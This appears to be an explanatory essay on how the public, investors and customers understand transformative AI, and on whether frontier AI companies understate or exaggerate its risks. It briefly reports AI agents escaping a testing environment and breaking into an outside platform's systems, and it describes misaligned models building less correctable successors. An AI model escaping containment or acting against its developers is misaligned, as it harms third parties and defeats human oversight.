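# How well the public, investors and customers understand transformative AI, and how this shapes what AI companies say and sell

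## The stakes, the audiences and what it means to understand them

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A few companies are trying to build it, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies are called frontier developers because they make the most capable general AI models. They need money from investors, revenue from customers and some permission from the public. These three groups differ in what they know about advanced AI, what they believe about it and what they do as a result.

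### What the terms mean

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives a rough definition of transformative AI much like the one above, and then a more concrete one. Under the concrete definition, AI counts as transformative if it can do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that goes on to remake civilisation. It also counts if it can do, at about the cost of hiring people, the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or that earned more than half of the world's wages. Finally, it counts if a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, directly causes a change of that size. AI could meet these conditions without thinking like a person or being good at everything.

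Business people use the word "transformative" far more loosely. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Karnofsky wrote, later published a note explaining that it meant something much larger than a "4th industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions used by specialists and judged all of them somewhat ambiguous. So two people can agree that AI will be transformative when one means better office software and the other means the end of paid work.

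Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Its definitions also vary, as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has noted. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", while a 2023 Google DeepMind paper describes five levels of AGI, the lowest of which matches an unskilled person. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that an agreement between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft added the condition that the systems be able to generate around $100 billion in returns for early investors.

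Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. An AI could be transformative without being superintelligent, or even AGI. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up all of technology, even if it is bad at other things.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing their own successors, so that each generation speeds up the next. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet". *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI has written of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. The two companies may well be looking at much the same facts and defining the term differently, but someone who reads only the headlines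 would not know that.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could happen even if humanity survives, for example under a dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow.

### What is at stake, and how soon

The promised benefits are very large. Anthropic expects that a system able to do AI research would apply its skills to the rest of science, and it mentions more productive drug trials and rapid progress in robotics. Even if people keep setting the direction of research, it thinks a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that AI could soon contribute more to progress than the best humans in nearly every field. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him warning in the same post that people could lose control of AI.

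Some of the harms Anthropic lists could happen even if people keep control of AI, such as governments watching whole populations, manipulation tailored to each individual, and an economy in which human labour can no longer compete. The company also describes one way people could lose control. Today's models are occasionally misaligned, meaning they act against their developers' intentions. If such models build their successors, these faults could become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people can no longer correct them.

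Nobody knows how likely the worst outcome is. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence with current methods, says that the median AI researcher in one survey put the chance that the technology "kills us all" at about 10 percent. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown and worries more about a few organisations controlling AI and, through it, what everybody reads. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports both positions.

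In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more, and he stressed how little data he had. More data is available now. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. By Anthropic's account, the horizon was about four minutes for its best model in March 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) added that the skills relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures it examined, and traced it mostly to "reasoning"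 models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

The most direct evidence on self-improvement comes from inside Anthropic. The company says its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, though it concedes that line counts measure quantity, not quality. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal work. Anthropic's scores on a composite of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and none to faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to make a model), though human researchers were still in charge.

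The result deserves some caution because the composite is Anthropic's own version of an Epoch index, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. One fast year also doesn't guarantee another. Anthropic describes a future in which the trend stalls because research judgment doesn't improve with scale or because chips and electricity run short, though it considers this unlikely.

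Even if AI made laboratory research very fast, daily life would not change overnight. Anthropic points out that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. This makes the stakes unusually hard to judge from outside. People who go by what has changed at work or at the doctor's may see little cause for alarm and misjudge the next ten years, even if they are right about the present.

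### What companies need from each audience

A frontier developer needs a great deal of capital from investors before its products earn enough to cover its costs. OpenAI said in its charter that it expected to need "substantial resources". When the company created a new legal structure soon afterwards, co-founders Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that the main purpose was to raise more capital. The sums have since become much larger. Anthropic's first public share sale, in November 2026, raised $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

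Revenue from customers shows investors that somebody wants the product, and it pays for further development. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a cycle in which more revenue buys more compute, which keeps AI improving. He estimates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 for which he had figures. Of the three audiences, customers have the least reason to think about where the technology leads. A firm that buys a coding assistant has to know whether the code works but doesn't need an opinion on superintelligence.

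The public's contribution is harder to measure. Data centers take up land and use large amounts of electricity, and residents can fight them at planning hearings. Workers whose jobs change or disappear can ask their representatives for protection or for limits on AI. Voters can also elect people who want strict rules. So far, AI companies in the United States have faced only light regulation. TVW reports that President Trump has signed executive orders to limit regulation by the states. He also preferred a voluntary arrangement, in which intelligence agencies screen new models before release, to a binding mandate.

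Such tolerance can end. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks; OpenAI responded that it has industry-leading protections, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*. After Wang's post in November, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

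The audiences overlap. The same person may use a chatbot at work, own shares in its maker through a pension fund, and vote in elections. Messages also reach more than one audience, since anyone can read a prospectus (the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public), and investors read the essays that chief executives write for the public. This makes it harder, though not impossible, for a company to tell each group something different.

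### Awareness, belief and weight

"Understanding" the stakes can mean at least three things. Awareness is having heard a claim, such as that AI could cause human extinction. Belief is thinking the claim likely. Weight is letting the belief affect what one buys, votes for or pays.

Suppose a voter has heard that AI might wipe out humanity and thinks it likely, but votes for the candidate who promises to lower grocery prices. Her belief about AI has almost no effect on her vote. Prices affect her every week, while the candidates may not differ on AI, or she may doubt that any of them could do much about it. Her choice therefore doesn't show that she is confused or that she lied to a pollster about her belief.

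Karnofsky's case is almost the reverse. He thought transformative AI might well be unlikely within twenty years, but a 10 percent chance was enough for his argument. He wrote that this probability was important to Open Philanthropy's high ranking of AI among the causes it might fund. So a weak belief can affect funding when someone's job is to act on it, even though a strong belief may not change how someone votes. An investor may also fully believe a company's warning that its own technology is dangerous and still buy the shares, since a catastrophe would hurt people who own no shares just as much.

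Each level needs different evidence. A survey can measure whether people have heard of a risk and how probable they think it is. To measure weight, a researcher has to ask people to weigh the issue against others, or look at how they vote, which products they drop and what they will pay for a share or a bond. A poll showing widespread fear of AI is therefore little evidence of whether any politician or company needs to worry about that fear.

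People's beliefs are also hard to grade because experts disagree. Scher and LeCun both know the arguments about superintelligence and draw opposite conclusions, so it would be unfair to grade the public on whether it agrees with either of them. A fairer test is whether people know roughly what the companies are trying to build, what the serious claims about it are, and that these claims concern the coming years.

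How well each audience understands the stakes is a separate question from whether that understanding changes what AI companies say and sell. Well-informed people put little pressure on companies if they don't act on their beliefs. A company may also hold back a product for reasons unrelated to any audience, such as its founders' convictions or the fear of a lawsuit.

Companies can also influence their audiences. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes how other companies took up the term "recursive self-improvement" after Anthropic's June essay suddenly gave it a high profile. Anthropic planned to discuss the subject with lawmakers in the following months, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). The companies also hold most of the facts, so on some points outsiders cannot understand more than a company discloses. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's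 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster.

Critics disagree about how the companies use this advantage. Some think they play down dangers and upheavals that would alarm customers or voters, which is roughly Florida's complaint. Others think they exaggerate the stakes. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported that sceptics read Anthropic's startling pronouncements as business strategy. The companies say they warn openly and release their systems step by step so that society can adapt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his version of this a "middle way" between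 not building the technology and building it recklessly.

Some accusations don't fit neatly into any of these views. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, says that Anthropic's executives "wear two faces", warning the public about self-improving AI while boasting of it to prospective investors. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which Tegmark also signed, instead describes a company that uses the same reputation for safety to win over "investors, employees, and the public".

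## The view that companies understate the stakes

Some of the harshest critics of AI companies think the companies' warnings are too mild. They argue that the people who build advanced AI see a serious chance of catastrophe, while most people outside the industry vote, shop and invest as though the chance were close to zero. In their view, a company that described the risk bluntly would lose customers, investors or political goodwill, so companies soften the message or give different audiences different versions of it. As a result, outsiders never get to make an informed choice about a danger they share.

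### What insiders believe

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He didn't call the safety work at either company fake, but according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he considered it inadequate to the pressure and thought private companies should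 not be making this decision alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he believed Anthropic was trying its best. In a follow-up reported in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he said that the risk from present models was low and that he worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising highly capable AI, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

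Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and nobody has a method for checking it. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* misreported it as "under 10%", the opposite of what he wrote. Other public estimates are similar. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, at 10 to 20 percent and Elon Musk at up to 20 percent. Dario Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction.

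Marks's remark about seniority would be strong evidence if it were based on a count, because senior staff see the most. However, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety concerns, so its most senior people were worried before they had seen any of today's models. A letter Marks shared is a broader sign of concern, though it doesn't show how large each signatory thinks the risk is. In it, more than 1,000 research staff at frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”*.

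### What outsiders make of it

The news coverage of Hubinger's post suggests that the public had not already absorbed these estimates. Axios described an online panic among people who had just discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. It pointed out that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster from a plane or a drug, whereas inside a lab such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

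In *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that politicians had the same gap in understanding some years earlier. His example is SB 1047, a Californian bill, vetoed by the governor, that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares noticed that Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance discussed AI regulation in terms of competition with China and protection for established companies. He concluded that politicians saw a normal young industry trying to write its own rules. He partly blamed the bill's supporters, reasoning that people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports.

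### What plain speech might cost

Of the risks companies take by speaking frankly about AI, losing political support is the easiest to document. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" after Clark wrote that developers were growing powerful systems they did not fully understand. Despite this attack, Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere.

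The claim that candor about risk would lose companies customers is more speculative. A reader of *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagined OpenAI announcing a 10 percent chance that its AGI would kill over a billion people while Meta went on dismissing such talk. He guessed that OpenAI would lose a great deal of business and might also attract regulators. Another reader replied that Amodei had already given a figure of about 25 percent without any significant loss that the reader knew of. The evidence so far favors the second reader, as the frontier companies' revenue has multiplied since.

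On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The warning led to speculation that the banks handling the sale would lower the valuation or postpone it, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. The sale went ahead in November. Nobody can know what it would have raised if Amodei had kept quiet, but his warning did not deter enough investors to stop it.

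So the financial part of the argument is weaker than its proponents suppose, but it still has some force because executives act on the costs they expect. A sales team that fears losing a contract will tone down its language even if the customer wouldn't have minded.

### Softened language and "two faces"

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "will couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. He later told WIRED that he had heard colleagues at Anthropic use the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

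The evidence for this is thin. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist who covers AI, told Fortune (2026) that Coxon had revealed nothing confidential about the practices that worried him. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. In his favour, Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he left before any of his shares vested and so gained nothing from a higher valuation. Hubinger and Marks backed him on what insiders believe, but his claim about how executives talk to the press rests mostly on his own word.

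Max Tegmark said that Anthropic's executives "wear two faces". He said they tell the public that self-improving AI could cause human extinction within a decade, but privately present it to investors as a "competitive advantage". The Future of Life Institute published his accusation on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. He also asked whether the return on the shares was worth risking the lives of investors' loved ones.

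Coxon thinks companies give the public a mild account of the stakes, while Tegmark thinks they give the public a frightening one and boast to investors. Both could be right if executives adjust what they say to their audience. But Tegmark overstates the institute's evidence when he says "in private", because much of it comes from public documents, including Anthropic's own essay on self-improvement and its prospectus. The exception is an investor presentation that leaked in 2023 and promised a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching".

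The MisAnthropic Statement came out the same day with at least 80 signatories. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and Soares, according to Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile opinion piece. The statement says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

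The signatories object that people trust Anthropic because it talks about the danger. They don't complain that the company hides it. Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment.

### The case for full candor

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is its thesis. Before it was published, Yudkowsky said that people have always disliked sounding alarmist, but that someone "just has to say what's actually happening" and see how the world responds (Albergotti, 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*).

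Soares's case for candor is largely practical. He thinks people who fear superintelligence often talk about something more respectable, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. This takes up listeners' attention with a lesser problem, and they can often tell that the speaker is holding something back. They also take a belief less seriously when the speaker seems ashamed of it. At one dinner, the boldest thing Soares's companions would say to an elected official was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger, and that self-improving AI might start to wipe people out in as little as three years.

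He also cites the reception of his book as evidence. Of about seven national security professionals whom he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. That is a striking result for such a blunt book, but the sample is tiny, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. None of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it in public, so candor had more effect on what some politicians said in conversation than on what they told voters.

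Soares wrote mainly for people who work on AI policy. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* applies the same principle to companies and drafts a statement for them to publish. The statement says that AGI could cause human extinction, that the company wishes it did not have to build AGI, and that it is doing so because of specific circumstances. It also names observations that would make the company strongly consider stopping. One reader proposed a less ambitious web page giving the leadership's estimate of the chance that AI kills more than a billion people. The company would link to that page whenever it used words like "safety" or "catastrophe", so that customers could reach the estimate directly from a product announcement.

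However, full candor might not produce the message Soares wants. A critic in the discussion of his essay, who assumed a risk of about 25 percent, said he could not honestly tell people that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop", because a badly designed stop could make matters worse. Many company leaders may think the same. If so, being candid would mean telling the public that the risk is frighteningly high and also arguing that development should continue.

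### Warnings without matching conduct

Anthropic's defenders can reply that its leaders have been saying these things for years. In May 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*. Two months earlier, Anthropic had published a statement saying that no one had solved the problem of making powerful systems reliably safe, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. When CNN asked the company about Hubinger's estimate, it pointed to his follow-up post, in which he stood by his concern about future systems. These public statements are hard to reconcile with a plan to keep the danger secret.

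The critics answer that a warning misleads if the speaker's conduct doesn't match it. The Future of Life Institute says that in 2026 Anthropic abandoned a promise to pause unsafe development, and that the company would not back California's safety bill until legislators had stripped out key provisions. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, says that if Anthropic is serious, it should stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and push for a law that makes its competitors stop too. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried, but argues that by building AI anyway they make it "okay for anybody to build AI".

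This doesn't prove that the companies disbelieve their own warnings. A person can think a technology is very dangerous and still build it if she expects that a more careless rival will build it otherwise. Marks gives roughly this explanation and also cites commercial incentives. Stanciuc calls the situation a trap rather than hypocrisy.

The charge of misleading people is harder to dismiss, because listeners judge a warning partly by what the speaker does next. If a company warns of a 10 percent chance of extinction while hiring, launching products and selling shares, people may reasonably conclude that nobody there means it literally. A sincere warning can therefore leave people less worried than the speaker is. To fix this, the company would have to change course or explain, as prominently as it warns, why it is carrying on. Publishing more warnings of the same kind wouldn't be enough.

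### What the view predicts

If companies understate the stakes, their staff should describe a risk more starkly to each other than the company does to investors and customers. Tegmark's version of this view also predicts that companies will describe self-improving AI mainly as a danger in essays for the public and mainly as an asset in pitches to investors. If the same warnings appeared just as prominently in all of these places, that would be evidence against both the general view and Tegmark's version.

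If companies understate the stakes, people should also become more alarmed as they learn more. The response to Coxon's thread in September 2026 fits this well. It drew more than 110 million views within about a day, although Hinton, Musk and Amodei had given similar odds before. But view counts don't measure how many people were persuaded, and Hubinger's phrase "kill all humans" may have frightened people more than the 10 percent did. It would be stronger evidence if people were more worried after they had time to hear the arguments, including the case that the danger is overblown.

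## The view that companies exaggerate the stakes

Other critics think AI companies make the stakes sound larger than they are. They often make two arguments without separating them. The first is that companies talk about world-changing AI for commercial gain, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and because alarmed politicians may write rules that burden smaller rivals. The second is that frightening talk has turned people against a useful technology, whether or not speakers such as Dario Amodei believe what they say.

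### Warnings as advertising

Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* argues that talk of society-wide risk works as marketing because it makes a product seem to have endless potential and suggests that its makers must control it to keep it out of the wrong hands. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of doom and promises of abundance are two versions of the same hype.

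Anthropic's June 2026 essay on self-improvement met with this suspicion at once. James (2026), in *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, asked whether it was more "marketing hype and bluster" and pointed out that faster development would require more compute. According to *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel*, the computer scientist Cal Newport noticed that the essay seems to call for a worldwide pause but says only that the world should slow down "if it were possible". A company that makes such a conditional call does not have to slow its own work until its rivals agree to stop too.

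Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use. Two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch security products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) added that Huang has his own interest, since Nvidia sells more chips if governments restrict AI less.

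Huang's explanation fits warnings about hacking better than warnings about extinction, because a firm that fears hackers can buy protection, while nobody sells protection against extinction. Warnings of extinction can help sales only indirectly, by persuading people that such a dangerous system must also be very capable. That might impress an investor betting on the next ten years, but it is less relevant to a law firm that wants its contracts checked.

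The warnings have also helped Anthropic attract customers and staff. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) describes them as product differentiation that marks Anthropic out as the careful company, and reports that Coxon joined because of its reputation for safety.

### Warnings as a bid for favorable rules

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Suppose the law requires a safety test that costs $10 million per model. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford the test, but a start-up might have to give up. The rule would appear to restrain the large company, but the company could gain from it by facing less competition.

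David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, has accused Anthropic of exaggerating the stakes for longer than most. In May 2025 he said on the *All-In* podcast that losing control of superintelligence and widespread job loss were "legitimate things to worry about", but that people were hyping them beyond any evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's admiring profile, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). That October he accused the company of fear-mongering and said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory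 capture"*.

By August 2026 the dispute was about a proposed body that would test and approve AI models before release. It was modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. He predicted it would lead to long delays, a Chinese victory and "pure regulatory capture". Fortune (2026) countered that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

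Sacks's objections don't fit together well. A queue would delay Anthropic's models too, so it would help the company only if it hurt rivals more. That could happen, for example, if rivals had no approved models to sell while they waited. But if the queue mainly slowed the whole American industry and let China win, Anthropic would lose too.

Amodei replied in a post on X that Anthropic has supported policies that slow the frontier companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate power but blamed scaling laws, the regular improvement in models as developers put more resources into them (Ma, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, 2026). If he is right, the largest companies would keep much of their lead without help from regulators. Sacks answered that governments often write rules because rich industry groups ask for them (The Indian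 Express, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*, 2026).

Reading each bill to see who would pay to comply would settle this. A law that applies only to the largest developers can hardly crush start-ups. Anthropic's alleged refusal to back California's safety bill until legislators had weakened it also fits Sacks's theory badly, because it looks more like a company protecting itself from regulation than one trying to impose heavy rules on everybody. Reuters, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, similarly said that the biggest AI companies want less regulation, or want to shape the rules as governments write them.

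Huang has called chief executives who ask governments for regulation "deeply conflicted", according to *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'*, but chief executives have a conflict of interest whether or not they ask for regulation.

### Telling a sales pitch from a sincere warning

The marketing argument shows that a company can gain from a warning, which is some reason to check the warning but no reason to think it false or insincere. A roofer profits if you believe his warning that your roof is about to leak, and he may still be right. Better evidence would come from cases where a company that believed its warnings would act differently from one that didn't.

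One such case is the warnings people gave before they had anything to sell. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, thinks the fear of AI is a "doomsday cult" with no basis in technical reality. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) quotes him as saying that its followers have predicted the end of humanity since the early 2000s. Sankar means this as an insult, but it counts against the argument that such predictions are marketing, because people who made them twenty years ago had no chatbots to sell.

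People who gave something up to speak about the risks can still gain attention or admiration, but they don't profit from a higher share price. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about them, and Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying "This is not a marketing stunt". Sacks, however, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

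The theory that Anthropic staged it is hard to believe. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, publicly backed Coxon. State of AI argues that no bank preparing a share sale wants such headlines a few weeks before meeting investors, and that companies normally spend money to suppress such messages. A simpler explanation is that a company that recruits people who fear extinction will sometimes hire some who say so in public.

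Still, employees' sincerity doesn't prove that the company publishes its warnings for sincere reasons. Internal documents would be better evidence, because if the warnings were a sales pitch, emails and board papers should be calmer than the public essays. Coxon's account of what executives say in private suggests the opposite. The lawsuits against OpenAI may eventually make relevant company documents public.

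Decisions that cost the companies money could help too. A company gives up revenue when it restricts a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, though it may also win publicity.

The timing of the warnings is mixed evidence for this view. Amodei once predicted that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs. As Anthropic approached its share sale, he toned this down and described AI as a multiplier of output, and Ma found a similar change in Sam Altman's language at OpenAI. If frightening talk attracted investors, both men had a reason to keep it up. Yet Amodei also called for slower development shortly before the sale. A cynic could say that executives choose fear or optimism depending on which sells at the time, but nothing an executive said could count against that theory.

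Sacks has moved away from treating the warnings only as a ploy. In September he said that Amodei should explain how Anthropic will make AI safe or "step aside and let someone else lead it", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside’*. By November he was arguing that the company was racing towards self-improving AI faster than anyone. Max Tegmark makes a similar complaint, although he wants to stop the race and Sacks wants America to win it. But after the share sale, Wilcox (2026) repeated the older charge in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, accusing Anthropic of amplifying fear to tilt the rules in its favor.

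### Which doubts about AI have held up

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who used to write the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, make a more careful objection that doesn't depend on anybody's motives. In a 2025 guide to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but slow. Developers first have to turn a model into a useful product. Then people have to learn to use it, and organizations and laws have to adapt. Each stage can move only so fast. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century despite the obvious drawbacks. An AI that improved its own design would not remove such obstacles. If they are right, a company can exaggerate without lying, by equating progress in the laboratory with change in the world.

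In 2025, they wrote that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. That claim is hard to defend after METR's findings at Anthropic, even though human researchers are still in charge there.

They also thought that controlling AI did not seem "particularly hard", even if the AI didn't share its developers' aims. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach shows a leading company failing to control its AI, though it doesn't show that control is impossible. It also weakens Sankar's claim that the fears have no technical basis, although breaking into a website is far less serious than ending humanity.

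They also made two more specific predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, counts predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that have failed or soon will. But the persuasion prediction covers only persuading people to act against their own interests, so an AI could win every debate without refuting it.

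Their central claim, that AI's effects will be slow, has held up better. In August, Platformer (2026) found mixed data and no AI jobs crisis yet. Even the LessWrong critique accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, and the frontier companies' rapid revenue growth gives that view some support. But firms can pay for AI tools long before they reorganize their work around them.

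So the sceptics have a better record on jobs than on what AI can do. This doesn't refute Amodei's warning about white-collar work, which was about the coming years. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because it is about AI's effects rather than its capabilities. Only evidence from workplaces and institutions could overturn it, and that evidence will arrive more slowly than benchmark scores.

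### Whether frightening talk has caused a backlash

Huang is the best-known proponent of the argument that dire warnings about AI do harm. In January 2026 he said that "very well-respected people who have painted a doomer narrative" had done a lot of damage, as TechSpot reported. He thought pessimism was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. In May he added that apocalyptic warnings from chief executives with a "God complex" could cause shortages of critical workers (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*). Presumably people won't train for a job they expect AI to take.

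Others worry more about how fear affects policy. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a 2024 think-tank report, argued that scare tactics crowd out reasoned debate. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, favor spreading defenses across society over keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because restricting access depends on a single barrier holding. They fear that governments that neglect those defenses will eventually adopt harsher, less effective measures.

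In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said Amodei's warnings had helped to fuel the American backlash against AI, especially against data centers, and asked him to be a more positive advocate for his industry. Amodei replied that his messages had been about equally balanced between risks and benefits. He blamed a decades-old "crisis of trust", in which people suspect companies and governments of finding new ways "to screw them over" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought that actually curing cancer would help, but that an advertisement promising AI will cure it would not.

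Coxon did not start the backlash against data centers. Three separate trackers found that opinion shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, half a year before he resigned, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Another Anthropic researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had resigned in February with a warning that "the world is in peril", but his post reached only about a million views. In a later poll, 77 percent of respondents worried about higher electricity rates, a concern that can arise without any talk of superintelligence.

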